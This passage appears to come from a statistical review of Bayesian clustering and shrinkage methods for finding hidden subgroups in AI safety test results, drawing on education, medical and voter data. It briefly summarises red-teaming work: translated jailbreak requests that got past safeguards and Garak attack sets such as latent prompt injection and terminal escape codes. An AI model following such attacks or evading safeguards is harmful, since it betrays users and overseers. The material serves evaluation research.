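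The data made a single cluster more probable under all three priors. The last column is misleading on its own, because someone who used only the adjusted prior would conclude that the schools almost certainly form several clusters, while someone who used the default would think a single cluster slightly more likely than not. The 6.4% is low because the adjusted prior had almost ruled out a single cluster. Under the default prior, the data multiplied the odds of a single cluster by about six.

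Effects can vary within a cluster in this model, so a single cluster means only that one normal distribution describes the variation well enough. Small classes could still have had different effects in different places.

The number of clusters also depended on priors other than the one on α. When Lee kept the adjusted prior on α but widened the priors on the overall average effect and on the spread of the component means, the average number of clusters fell from 4.47 to 2.85, and the probability of a single cluster rose from 6.4% to 31.8%. An evaluator who varies only the prior on α could miss much of the uncertainty about the number of clusters.

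The estimated effects changed much less. A school's estimate typically differed by 0.009 between the default and adjusted priors, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.23 across schools. The median effect fell from 0.189 to 0.186. As in the simulations, the upper end of the distribution moved more, with the 99th percentile rising from 0.803 to 0.853.

The 95% intervals excluded zero for the same three schools under both priors. The average effect is also above zero, so this doesn't make the three schools a hidden subpopulation. Similarly, in a safety test, evidence that conversation length affects failures in some slice doesn't show that its effect there is unusual. Evaluators looking for unusual slices need to compare each slice's effect with the effects in other slices instead of with zero.

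### Shared classrooms and related prompts

The three schools came from Lee's main analysis, which gives each classroom its own random shift to allow for dependence between pupils in the same class. An unusually good teacher, for example, can raise the scores of a whole class. When Lee instead fitted a separate regression in each school and used standard errors that ignore this dependence, the intervals excluded zero for 22 schools, under both the default and the adjusted prior.

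The two analyses also differ in other ways, so dependence may not explain the whole change from 3 to 22. Still, the choice of first-stage analysis affected these conclusions far more than the choice between the two priors. The clustering model treats the first-stage standard errors as known, so it can't correct them if they are too small, and noise then appears as real differences between schools.

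Related prompts raise the same issue in a safety test. Paraphrases of one request correspond to pupils in one classroom, and an unusually difficult request can make several of them fail. Earlier examples assumed that all paraphrases of a request succeed or fail together. More generally, if each request has m paraphrases and their results have correlation ρ, the variance of the slice's observed failure rate grows by a factor of

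1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 10 requests with five paraphrases each, a correlation of 0.2 between paraphrases of the same request means the 50 attempts provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as 17. Evaluators can use the formula behind these figures to correct the standard errors before clustering.

### Writing interventions and a vocabulary checklist

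Lee also reanalysed 48 studies of whether extra writing in class improves achievement, treating each study as one unit. The studies had 5,576 participants in total, and the average effect was 0.222 standard deviations. The posterior probability of a single cluster was 55% under the default prior, 53% under the count prior and 19% under the adjusted prior. When Lee kept the adjusted prior on α but widened the other priors, the probability rose from 19% to 55%.

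Again, the individual estimates varied less across priors than the clusters did. The intervals excluded zero for the same 13 studies under the default and adjusted priors. Under the count prior, they also excluded zero for two more studies, but both extra intervals ended so close to zero that random error in the sampling could explain the difference.

Lee had no independent measure of the true effects in either analysis, so the results show how much the answers depend on the priors but can't confirm the clusters. Lee looked at how the writing effects varied with school grade and programme length only after fitting the model, so any patterns found this way are suggestions for new studies.

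A third data set, in which 500 people marked which of 13 words they knew, is closer to repeated yes-or-no attempts. Lee used a model in which the log odds that a person marks a word equal the person's ability minus the word's difficulty, and clustered the people by ability. This time the posterior probability of a single cluster was below 1% under all three priors, and the average number of clusters was 4.4, 4.3 and 6.7, respectively.

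These data give consistent evidence against one normal distribution of ability, but the number of clusters depends on the prior. They don't show that distinct types of people exist, because a skewed distribution could give the same result. The largest component held about 80–87% of the population. Because 63 people marked all 13 words, the test gives little information about differences among the most able.

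Sampling was also difficult. Lee fitted the vocabulary model under six priors, and five of the fits needed a third run before they converged. The estimated ability distribution differed about as much between the default and adjusted priors as it did between sets of chains run under the same prior. Evaluators should make the same comparison before attributing a small change in the worst slices to the prior.

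### Leukaemia patients and known subtypes

Medical researchers can sometimes compare the clusters with existing categories. In acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, doctors have defined subtypes mainly by how the cells look. Castelletti and Consonni (2021), in *Bayesian graphical modeling for heterogeneous causal effects*, analysed protein levels in 256 newly diagnosed patients and asked whether changing the level of one protein would have different effects in different patients.

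The Dirichlet process mixture gives each cluster its own causal network, a set of arrows showing which proteins directly influence which others. A protein's parents are the proteins with arrows pointing to it. Within a cluster, the model estimates the effect of protein s on protein Y by regressing Y on s and the parents of s. The coefficient on s is the causal effect, because including the parents removes the influence of common causes in the network. If Y is a parent of s, the effect is zero.

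The model gives each patient an individual estimate by averaging over possible networks and cluster assignments, treating both as unknown. Castelletti and Consonni found that the effects of protein regulation differed between patients. The clusters only mildly resembled the traditional subtypes.

This comparison uses information from outside the protein data, but it is hard to interpret. The aim was to find differences that the traditional subtypes miss, so a close match would have added little to existing diagnoses. A weak match could mean either that the clusters captured something new or that they were artefacts of the model. The mouse-cell clusters described in the previous section also matched known cell types only partly.

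A more decisive check would be to test whether patients in different clusters respond differently to treatments that target these proteins. The data are observational, so the estimated effects are predictions about interventions that nobody carried out. The estimates also depend on the network containing the important common causes. If an unmeasured factor affects two proteins, their association can appear in the model as an effect of one on the other.

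Evaluators would face the same ambiguity if they compared clusters of test cases with recorded attributes. Clusters that closely match the test cases' languages may only reproduce the existing slices, while clusters that match no recorded attribute could be a hidden subpopulation or noise. Evaluators should decide beforehand what result would count as evidence against the clusters.

### How clinical studies check their clusters

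*Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (Vilsmeier, Eibensteiner and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 papers on methods that cluster patients and use the clusters to model an outcome. Of these, 31 aimed to identify subgroups and 48 included real data. The review doesn't report how often researchers confirmed the clusters in new patients. It also excludes papers that only applied an existing method, so even a count from these 55 wouldn't show how common such confirmation is in ordinary clinical research.

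The review shows that all of the methods except product partition models choose a single clustering and then treat it as known, which hides an important source of uncertainty. Product partition models instead put a prior on all possible partitions, and the most popular version uses the same prior as the Dirichlet process. The 20 papers that obtained a posterior distribution for the number of clusters all appeared in statistics journals. The applications in biomedical and public health journals all used simpler methods that cluster patients by their covariates and use the outcome only afterwards.

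One advantage of those simpler methods is that researchers can use the outcome to check the clusters, as long as it played no part in forming them. Vilsmeier and colleagues describe a study in which Bayer and colleagues formed nine clusters from genetic and clinical data on 1,323 patients with myeloid cancers, which include acute myeloid leukaemia. These clusters predicted survival better than the established risk categories did, and combining the two improved the predictions further.

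This is better evidence than a good fit to the data that produced the clusters, but it doesn't show that there are nine distinct diseases. Clusters can predict well by dividing a continuous range of risk into intervals. Vilsmeier and colleagues similarly note that a model may predict adequately without recovering the true subgroups, but a study that aims to identify subgroups needs its clusters to match them.

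Stability is another common check. Palomino-Echeverria and colleagues, also described in the review, clustered 766 patients with liver cirrhosis in many ways. They repeated each clustering on 1,000 resampled data sets and kept it only if the new clusters overlapped with the original ones by at least 85% on a standard measure of similarity. After they grouped similar results, five different ways of dividing the patients remained. Stability therefore doesn't show that a clustering is the only reasonable one, or which of the five is most useful.

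For a safety test, evaluators could cluster requests by their text and recorded attributes alone, then compare failure rates between clusters. This would let them use the failures to check the clusters, which they can't do when hdpGLM or the count model has already used the failures to form them. As with profile regression, though, the clusters may have nothing to do with safety. Vilsmeier and colleagues found no studies that compared the performance of the two approaches. Also, 38 of the 55 papers included no software code, which makes the methods harder to reproduce.

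### Voters and Simpson's paradox

Political scientists have used Dirichlet process models to study senators' priorities, immigrants' turnout and public support for welfare, among other subjects. Ferrari's 2020 paper introduced hdpGLM, which clusters individuals by their covariate effects, and applied it to the subjects of two earlier studies. Ferrari used the analysis to show how Simpson's paradox can appear when researchers ignore hidden groups.

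Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship in the combined data disappears or reverses within every group. Suppose a safety instruction lowers an assistant's failure rate from 40% to 30% for people who ask on behalf of someone else, and from 2% to 1% for everyone else. If the first group makes up 10% of the cases without the instruction and 50% of those with it, the overall failure rate rises from 5.8% to 15.5%, so the instruction seems harmful even though it helps both groups.

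Ferrari's later paper on the software illustrates a milder version with the invented welfare data described earlier, in which neighbourhood inequality increases support for welfare in one cluster and reduces it in the other. An ordinary regression explains 95% of the variation in support and finds a small, highly statistically significant positive effect of inequality. An analyst could not tell from either result that inequality reduces support in part of the sample.

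The unexplained variation is a clue to the clusters, because its standard deviation is 2.02 in the ordinary regression but only about 1.0 within each cluster. A typical safety test is harder because its outcomes are yes-or-no, and the failure rate alone determines their variance.

The full paradox is also harder for hdpGLM to handle than this example. In a linear regression, if group membership is unrelated to the covariate, the overall effect is roughly an average of the groups' effects, so it can't have the opposite sign to all of them. The full paradox therefore requires the groups to differ in their covariates, as they do in the safety instruction example. The prior in the non-hierarchical version of hdpGLM doesn't allow for such differences. Informative outcomes can overcome this prior, but rare failures may not provide enough information to do so.

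To confirm the groups, Ferrari suggests comparing the prediction errors of hdpGLM and an ordinary regression. This comparison can be misleading if it uses the people the models were fitted to, because their answers helped determine their clusters. For new people whose clusters are unknown, hdpGLM's best single prediction averages over the clusters and may be no more accurate than the ordinary regression's. A better test is to compare how much probability each model gives to the new people's answers, because two separate groups produce a different spread of answers from one group.

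Ferrari points out that education or gender could explain differences of this kind. If a new survey recorded these attributes, researchers could check whether the effect of inequality differs by education or gender. This would test a specific explanation without depending on the original cluster assignments.

Explaining differences between countries takes more data. In a second invented example, Ferrari fits the hierarchical model to five countries and estimates how a national gender gap changes the effect of income on support for welfare. The estimate is −0.74, with a 95% interval from −3.01 to 1.58. These numbers are only illustrative, because Ferrari kept the run very short to demonstrate the software. Even in a long run, though, five countries would provide little information about a national feature. An evaluator with results in five languages would have the same difficulty learning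 whether the amount of training text explains the differences between languages.

### What carries over to AI tests

These applications show that researchers can fit the models to real data of roughly the size that evaluators collect. They don't show that an AI system's users or requests form hidden groups, because that depends on the system and its users. Differences between patients may also last for years, whereas a new version of an AI system can remove a dangerous group or create another within weeks.

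Project STAR had about 73 pupils per school and a detailed test score for each, yet the data barely distinguished one school's effect from another's. Yes-or-no responses provide less information than test scores, so evaluators who use them to cluster covariate effects will probably need far more than 73 attempts per slice, unless the differences between slices are very large.

Evaluators can run experiments on AI assistants that would be slow, expensive or impossible with pupils and patients. Suppose a cluster suggests that an assistant fails more often when people ask on behalf of someone else. Evaluators can write new pairs of requests that differ only in this respect, submit each one many times and compare the failure rates. This test could confirm the difference even if the number of clusters in the original analysis depended entirely on the prior.

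## What AI safety tests show about hidden differences

AI safety tests often find large differences between slices that evaluators defined in advance. There is much less evidence of hidden differences, and it comes mainly from tests that send a system the same prompt many times.

### Differences by type of request

The largest known differences are between risk categories. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a mid-2025 test of 20 commercial models against ten safety policies, using 226 English prompts. On average, 4.3% of responses broke the misinformation policy, compared with 75.7% for the privacy and impersonation policy. A model's overall score is a poor predictor of its score in any one category. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score but responded safely to only 45.5% of the privacy prompts, while Command R had the worst overall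 score but responded safely to 90.9% of the misinformation prompts.

Each category had only 20 to 25 prompts. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave 10 safe responses out of 22 (45.5%), with a Wilson interval from 27% to 65%. The averages over 20 models are more precise, but they depend on what counts as a failure. Contreras, who works for the company that makes the testing tool, counts any impersonation of a public figure as unsafe and notes that developers may see some impersonations as satire.

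*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers 14 newer models and 335 narrow risk categories, with two prompts per category in each of four languages. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.89 overall but only 0.21 on automated decision-making. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These uniform scores have no variation to cluster, and they don't show how either model would respond to a prompt that got past the filter.

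### Differences by language and tone

Safety differences between languages have shrunk quickly in leading models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that in 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training text. The translated requests got past a widely used model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% for the English originals. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in widely used languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats Deng and colleagues' test, MultiJail, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. Across 81,900 prompts and responses, the gap was within ±1% for all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

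Other models still show gaps, including the Llama model described earlier. In AIR-BENCH Live, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. DeepSeek V3.2 was slightly safer outside English.

Random variation can also look like a difference between languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports that safety judgements of the same prompt agreed across 12 Indic languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means that all 12 versions got the same judgement, it could be this low even if language had no effect. A model with an 85% chance of responding safely to any prompt in any language would get the same judgement in all 12 languages for only about 14% of prompts. Running each prompt several times in each language would separate the effect of language from this randomness.

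Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt from every model configuration. Their statistical model gives each language an overall difficulty and lets individual prompts depart from it, so the effect of language, a covariate, varies between prompts. Prompts that were unexpectedly dangerous in another language were concentrated in topics involving physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Some of the largest departures came from severe mistranslations, so a cluster of dangerous prompts can result from a fault in the test.

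A user's tone can matter too. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on false or controversial claims, phrased either as a hesitant question or as a confident belief. The confident phrasing significantly reduced how often 10 of the models rejected the claims, by up to 15%. The other 7 may also react to tone, since a model with a real effect can miss the threshold for significance by chance, and the 17 effects may vary smoothly rather than form two groups. The estimate model described earlier could address this question by clustering the effects along with their standard errors.

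None of these tests sampled the requests of ordinary users, so they can't show whether an assistant is less safe for some hidden group of people. Tests that mention social groups can't show this either, because the people sending the prompts may not belong to the groups named in them. For example, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that 21 open-weight models gave weaker protection against attacks on disabled people than against attacks on prominent racial and religious groups.

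### When the raters differ

Recorded failure rates can also differ because of who scores the responses. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of the data, 104 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, so their disagreements can't come from differences in the chatbot's behaviour.

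The raters' majority verdict differed from the safety experts' verdict in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts found the conversation unsafe and the majority found it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The chatbot's failure rate would therefore be 26 percentage points higher with the experts' labels than with the majority's.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the full data, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In one example, the chatbot responds cheerfully to a mention of a lynching tree. Of the 25 White raters, 36% judged the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. If evaluators had assigned one slice of responses like this to White raters and another to Black raters, the recorded failure rates would be 36% and 70% even though the system behaved identically.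 A mixture model would probably put the slices in different clusters, and more attempts would only increase the probability it assigns to that separation.

Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and the typical difference was smaller. Over the whole data set, race alone had no clear effect on the ratings when they held the other characteristics constant, but combinations of characteristics had effects that an analysis by race alone would miss. East Asian women were roughly half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters of either sex to rate one safe.

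Evaluators can prevent this problem by having the same raters score every slice or assigning raters to responses at random. Automated judges need similar checks. Zhang and colleagues had two people score 300 responses, 30 in each of ten languages. The two raters agreed with the automated judge's safe-or-unsafe verdict 93–97% of the time, but with so few responses per language, the check could miss a moderate bias in one of them.

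### Prompts that fail only sometimes

Testing each prompt only once can hide differences between prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts. In three attempts at temperature 0, the least random setting, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. Broadwater then made 100 attempts at temperature 0 and 50 or 20 at higher temperatures. Many prompts that had looked safe failed at least once, and most prompts' estimated failure rates settled only after 20 to 50 attempts. Models that looked similar after three attempts differed in failure rate by up to a factor of two.

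The reason is simple arithmetic. A prompt with failure rate p produces no failures in N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^N:

| Attempts per prompt | Chance of no failures if the rate is 1% | Chance of no failures if the rate is 5% | Upper end of the Wilson interval after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 56% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 43% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 16% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 7% |
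| 150 | 22% | under 0.1% | 2.5% |

Even 150 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 2%. At that rate, the system would fail about 200 times if users sent the prompt 10,000 times. To show that a single prompt's failure rate is close to zero, evaluators therefore need hundreds or thousands of attempts, or they have to use results from similar prompts.

Broadwater concludes that tests with few attempts underestimate the risk. This is true of the number of prompts that can fail, but the average failure rate has the same expected value after 3 attempts as after 100. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show the distinction clearly. They gave two small open-weight models 5,694 prompts, first with 5 attempts per prompt and then with a separate set of 150:

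| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 attempts | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 attempts | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 attempts | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 attempts | 1,554 | 290 |

Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in Qwen's first five attempts, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the later 150. For Gemma, the figure was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%).

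These counts are strong evidence that failure rates differ between prompts. If every prompt had the same 7.5% failure rate with Qwen, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in the first five attempts, and practically all would have in 150. If every prompt had the same 0.63% failure rate with Gemma, about 3,490 prompts would have failed at least once in 150 attempts, 12 times the actual number.

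However, the differences don't have to form groups. Suppose the prompts' failure rates follow a single beta distribution, chosen to match Qwen's failure rate and the number of prompts that failed in five attempts. Most prompts then have rates very close to zero and a few have rates close to 100%, with a continuous range in between. This distribution predicts that about 1,460 prompts would fail at least once in 150 attempts, fairly close to the actual 1,554. The same calculation for Gemma gives about 210, compared with an actual 290. Distinct groups of prompts could explain the excess, but so could a different smooth distribution.

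Scoring errors could also contribute. If the automated judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, a prompt that produced only safe responses would have a 14% chance of at least one false failure in 150 attempts. That is almost as high as Qwen's 16.0%, although Gemma's 3.8% suggests that false alarms were much rarer for its responses. One researcher scored 200 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on 80% of them, with errors in both directions. Evaluators should read the transcripts of rare failures before treating them as real.

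Broadwater and Broadwater also found that a prompt's text helps to predict hidden failures. They trained a model on the results of the first five attempts and used it to rank the prompts that had not failed yet. The top 10% contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, so most hidden failures were ranked lower. For Qwen, counting failures among the 20 most similar prompts worked almost as well. When they tested the model, they kept prompts with the same intent together so it couldn't succeed just by recognizing close variants. Prompts with similar text therefore tend to have similar failure rates.

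### Clustering prompts by their text

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of similarity to cluster the prompts in security tests. It is the closest work to a Dirichlet process mixture of safety results, because the number of clusters is unknown and the test results help to determine it. It mainly aims to correct the average score and its uncertainty when many prompts are near-copies of one another.

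For n prompts, the number of clusters S has the prior

S = min(n, B + 1), B ~ Binomial(50n, 0.01),

which has a mean of about n/2 + 1. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For any value of S, an algorithm starts with each prompt in its own cluster and merges the most similar clusters until S remain. All prompts in a cluster have the same probability of a successful attack, with a uniform prior. If cluster k has Y_k successes in N_k attempts, the posterior is

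P(S | results) ∝ P(S) × m(N₁, Y₁) × … × m(N_S, Y_S),

where m is the same function as in the six-slice example.

The model therefore treats each cluster's results in the same way as the count model with a uniform base distribution. But a Dirichlet process gives every partition some prior probability, whereas here the text allows only one partition for each value of S. Suppose prompts 1 and 2 have similar wording, as do prompts 3 and 4. If attacks with prompts 1 and 3 always succeed and those with 2 and 4 always fail, the model can put all four in separate clusters, but it can't put 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. It would also fail to group people who ask on behalf of someone else if they worded their requests very differently. It has no covariates for the probability of success, so it can't cluster covariate effects either.

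Llewellyn and colleagues applied the model to four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source security scanner:

- ANSI escape (58 prompts) tries to make a model output terminal control codes, which can disrupt other software.
- Repeat (36 prompts) asks a model to repeat a string forever, to see whether it starts producing other data.
- Latent injection (64 prompts) hides an instruction in a text for translation from English to French.
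- Package hallucination (64 prompts) tries to elicit JavaScript code that uses packages which don't exist.

Each set was run 25 times on Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Both are small base models trained to predict text but not to refuse harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence about a modern assistant's safeguards.

To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted the results of prompts that they had held out when fitting the model. The table gives the mean absolute error for Mamba, followed by Pythia:

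| Attack | All prompts in one cluster | Clusters from text | Clusters labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI escape | 45.5 / 33.0 | 12.2 / 19.6 | 12.9 / 21.4 |
| Repeat | 22.0 / 17.9 | 13.8 / 12.8 | 9.5 / 11.7 |
| Latent injection | 22.5 / 22.8 | 21.7 / 18.2 | 18.9 / 17.3 |
| Package hallucination | 8.4 / 7.6 | 6.3 / 6.0 | 5.8 / 5.9 |

Clustering by text reduced the error by 4% to 73%. Treating every prompt as its own cluster was no better than using a single cluster, because the model then has no related prompts to help it predict a held-out one. The researchers spread the human-labelled clusters across the held-out sets, so the test measures how well the model predicts new variants of familiar attacks. An entirely new kind of attack would be harder to predict.

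Llewellyn and colleagues estimate that treating prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They count each cluster as one independent sample, which is the same as assuming a correlation of 1 within clusters in the earlier formula for related prompts. The true overstatement is therefore smaller if similar prompts have somewhat different success rates.

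The correction also changes what the average means, because each cluster gets the same weight however many prompts it contains. If eight near-identical prompts succeed 90% of the time and two unrelated prompts, each in its own cluster, succeed 10% of the time, the average is 74% by prompt but 37% by cluster. For the ANSI escape attacks, the ordinary average makes Mamba look more vulnerable than Pythia, at 31% compared with 21%. The figures are 26% and 24% with clusters derived from text, and 20% and 23% with human-labelled clusters, which reverses the order. Evaluators should decide beforehand whether they care about the average prompt or the average type of attack.

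There are two reasons to be cautious about the analysis. Llewellyn and colleagues describe their prior on S as relatively diffuse and report similar results under other diffuse priors. But under this prior, the expected number of clusters for 58 prompts is about 30, and the probability of fewer than 10 is below 1 in 100,000. The fitting method draws 10,000 values of S from this prior and reweights them, so the draws would almost never include a small number of clusters, even if a small number fit the results better. The published intervals also look too narrow. With 58 prompts and 25 attempts each, a 31% success rate in a single cluster should have a 95% interval of about 29% to 33%, but the published interval is 0.31 to 0.31.

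### Can small samples support full clustering?

Llewellyn and colleagues chose not to infer the cluster assignments from the attack results because, they argue, full Bayesian clustering would have too many parameters for small samples. This concern is partly justified, since Lee's simulations showed that the prior largely determines the number of clusters when estimates are imprecise. The text of the prompts adds information that is particularly useful when failures are rare.

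A Dirichlet process mixture averages over the possible partitions, rather than estimating a separate free parameter for every assignment and treating the result as certain. With little data, the posterior stays close to the prior. The answer may then be vague, but the similarity matrix shows this uncertainty. Allowing only one partition for each value of S removes much of it from the results without adding data.

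Whether 25 attempts per prompt are enough to tell two prompts apart depends on their failure rates. If one prompt fails in 2 of 25 attempts and another in 20, the results favour separate rates by about 420,000 to 1 under a uniform base distribution. If the first prompt never fails and the second fails twice, they favour a shared rate by about 3 to 1. In the Garak tests, full clustering could therefore have separated prompts with very different failure rates, but it would have revealed little about differences between rates close to zero. Modern assistants have failure rates this low in most safety tests.

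Llewellyn and colleagues suggest Bayesian clustering of the embeddings as an extension, which would show how uncertain the cluster assignments are. To find groups that the text doesn't reveal, the clustering would also need to use the test results. A sensible compromise would be a prior that makes prompts with similar text more likely to share a cluster, but still allows prompts with different wording to be grouped based on their results.

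### No direct application so far

No published study appears to have fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to AI safety results broken down by slice. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found none for either failure rates or covariate effects, but AI companies may have unpublished work of this kind.

Researchers have used related methods for other purposes. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) applies a mixture with two classes, safe and unsafe, to ratings of chatbot dialogue to tell helpful raters from hostile ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses partial pooling, but people define the groups beforehand. *Divisi* (2025) presents an interactive tool that searches for subgroups of prompts with high rates of unsafe responses. The next section compares this approach with mixture models.

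Zhang and colleagues have published responses suitable for a first trial, including ten attempts at each of 315 prompts in ten languages for every model configuration. A researcher could remove the language labels, fit a Dirichlet process mixture to the failure counts and check whether the clusters correspond to languages. The right answer is partly known for the Grok models, which failed much more often in English than in Bengali. If the mixture couldn't recover even this difference, evaluators would have little reason to trust it to find unlabelled groups.

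## Comparisons with shrinkage and automated slice search

Evaluators have simpler tools than a Dirichlet process mixture for both of its main uses. Shrinkage methods can estimate the failure rate of each slice evaluators already know, and slice discovery methods can search for unknown groups with high failure rates.

### Shrinkage estimates for known slices

Shrinkage methods use partial pooling to move each slice's observed failure rate towards a common value. The oldest is the James–Stein estimator. In the form used by Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, the estimate for slice j is

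μ + [1 − (J − 3)v / Σ nₖ(zₖ − μ)²]₊ (zⱼ − μ),

where zⱼ is the observed rate in slice j, μ is the overall rate, J is the number of slices and v is the variance of a single response. The plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. If the slices differ by no more than chance would produce, the bracket is close to zero and every slice gets nearly the overall rate.

James–Stein moves every slice by the same fraction, however many attempts it has. Empirical Bayes corrects this. It assumes that the true rates follow a normal distribution, estimates their variance σ² from the data, and gives slice j's own rate the weight

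σ² / (σ² + v/nⱼ).

This weight is the informativeness of a single slice. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) examines how the overall index I averages such weights. Lee defines I so that the odds I/(1 − I) are the geometric mean of the slices' odds. In the earlier example, true failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. If half the slices in a test have 20 attempts (weight 0.27) and half have 500 (weight 0.90), I is 0.65, which describes neither group well.

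In the earlier example, six slices had 1, 2, 1, 2, 9 and 8 failures in 50 attempts each. Slice 5 has an observed failure rate of 18%, which James–Stein shrinks to 16.4% and empirical Bayes to 15.4%. The mixture's most probable partition gives 17.6%. Shrinkage moves the estimates for the two dangerous slices towards those for the safe slices, while the mixture mostly moves them towards each other.

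Structured regression uses recorded attributes to decide where each estimate should move. It models the rate in slice j as θ₀ + θ′φⱼ, where φⱼ contains an indicator for each attribute value and one for the slice itself. It then chooses the coefficients that minimize

Σ (θ₀ + θ′φⱼ − zⱼ)² / sⱼ² + λ Σ |θₘ|,

where sⱼ is the standard error of zⱼ. With λ = 0, this returns the separate estimates, and with a very large λ every slice gets the same rate. In between, a small slice of medical questions in Swahili can borrow from other medical questions and from other questions in Swahili. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by checking how well the model predicts parts of the data left out of the fit.

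### Tests on hospital and speech data

Herlihy and colleagues compared these methods on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true results for all 32 combinations of race, age and gender. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 and estimated six measures for each combination, including accuracy and the share of patients the model would refer for extra care.

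Of the 5,000 patients in the data set, 2,689 were female and 620 were female and over 80, but only six were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Eight of the 32 slices had fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. The model referred 20% of patients overall. At that rate, an estimate of a slice's referral rate that uses only that slice's patients has a standard error of 16 percentage points with six patients, 8 points with 25 and 1.6 points with 620.

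All three shrinkage methods had substantially smaller average errors than separate estimates, especially in slices of at most 25 patients. The three performed similarly, though structured regression tended to do best in the small slices and empirical Bayes was marginally better in the larger ones. A more elaborate Bayesian method, which models the prediction scores, was less accurate and gave intervals that were too narrow. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a more complex model, such as a Dirichlet process mixture, will give better estimates.

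Structured regression also has an established way to calculate confidence intervals. In this test, its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true values about as often as they should. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate such intervals for the other two methods.

They also analysed the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. They had no larger population to check against, so they couldn't tell which estimates were more accurate. But the results did depend on the unit of analysis. They found evidence of an interaction between race and gender, beyond the separate effects of each, when they treated the recordings as independent, but that evidence was no longer clear when they averaged each speaker's recordings first.

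*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) combines empirical Bayes with an additive model of the attributes. It significantly outperformed James–Stein and structured regression on diabetes data and on a test of Llama-3-70B's income predictions, and did about as well as James–Stein on a data set of speech recordings. SureMap can also use results from other organizations that test the same model. Using such results roughly halved the typical error, compared with separate estimates, when Khodak and colleagues evaluated an income classifier in 50 US states and territories with only a tenth of the data. AI safety evaluators often have results from earlier tests, which could help in the same way if the slices behave alike.

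Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases the results towards smaller differences between groups, which can make a system look fairer than it is. Partial pooling can likewise hide a small dangerous slice.

### Hierarchical models for AI tests

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, adapts partial pooling to AI evaluations. It fits hierarchical Bayesian regressions in which test items belong to subdomains, such as a particular benchmark, and subdomains belong to domains, such as coding. The analyst chooses these groups before fitting the model. The evaluation results determine how much each group's estimate draws on data from the other groups, but they never move an item to a different group.

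In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimates its success rate at 47% in coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% in reasoning (83–85%). A plain average over items would be about 78%, mostly because there were far more reasoning items. HiBayES places overall performance midway between the two domains. Neither average reflects how often people ask for each kind of task, so *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* weights domains and subdomains by expected use.

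The prior in this example would be risky in a safety test with small slices because it puts the typical difference between domains at only about 0.1 in log odds. If the data clearly showed that the other slices fail at about 4%, a slice with 10 failures in 50 attempts would get an estimate below 5%, even though its observed rate is 20%. The coding and reasoning estimates stayed far apart only because each was based on more than 1,000 items.

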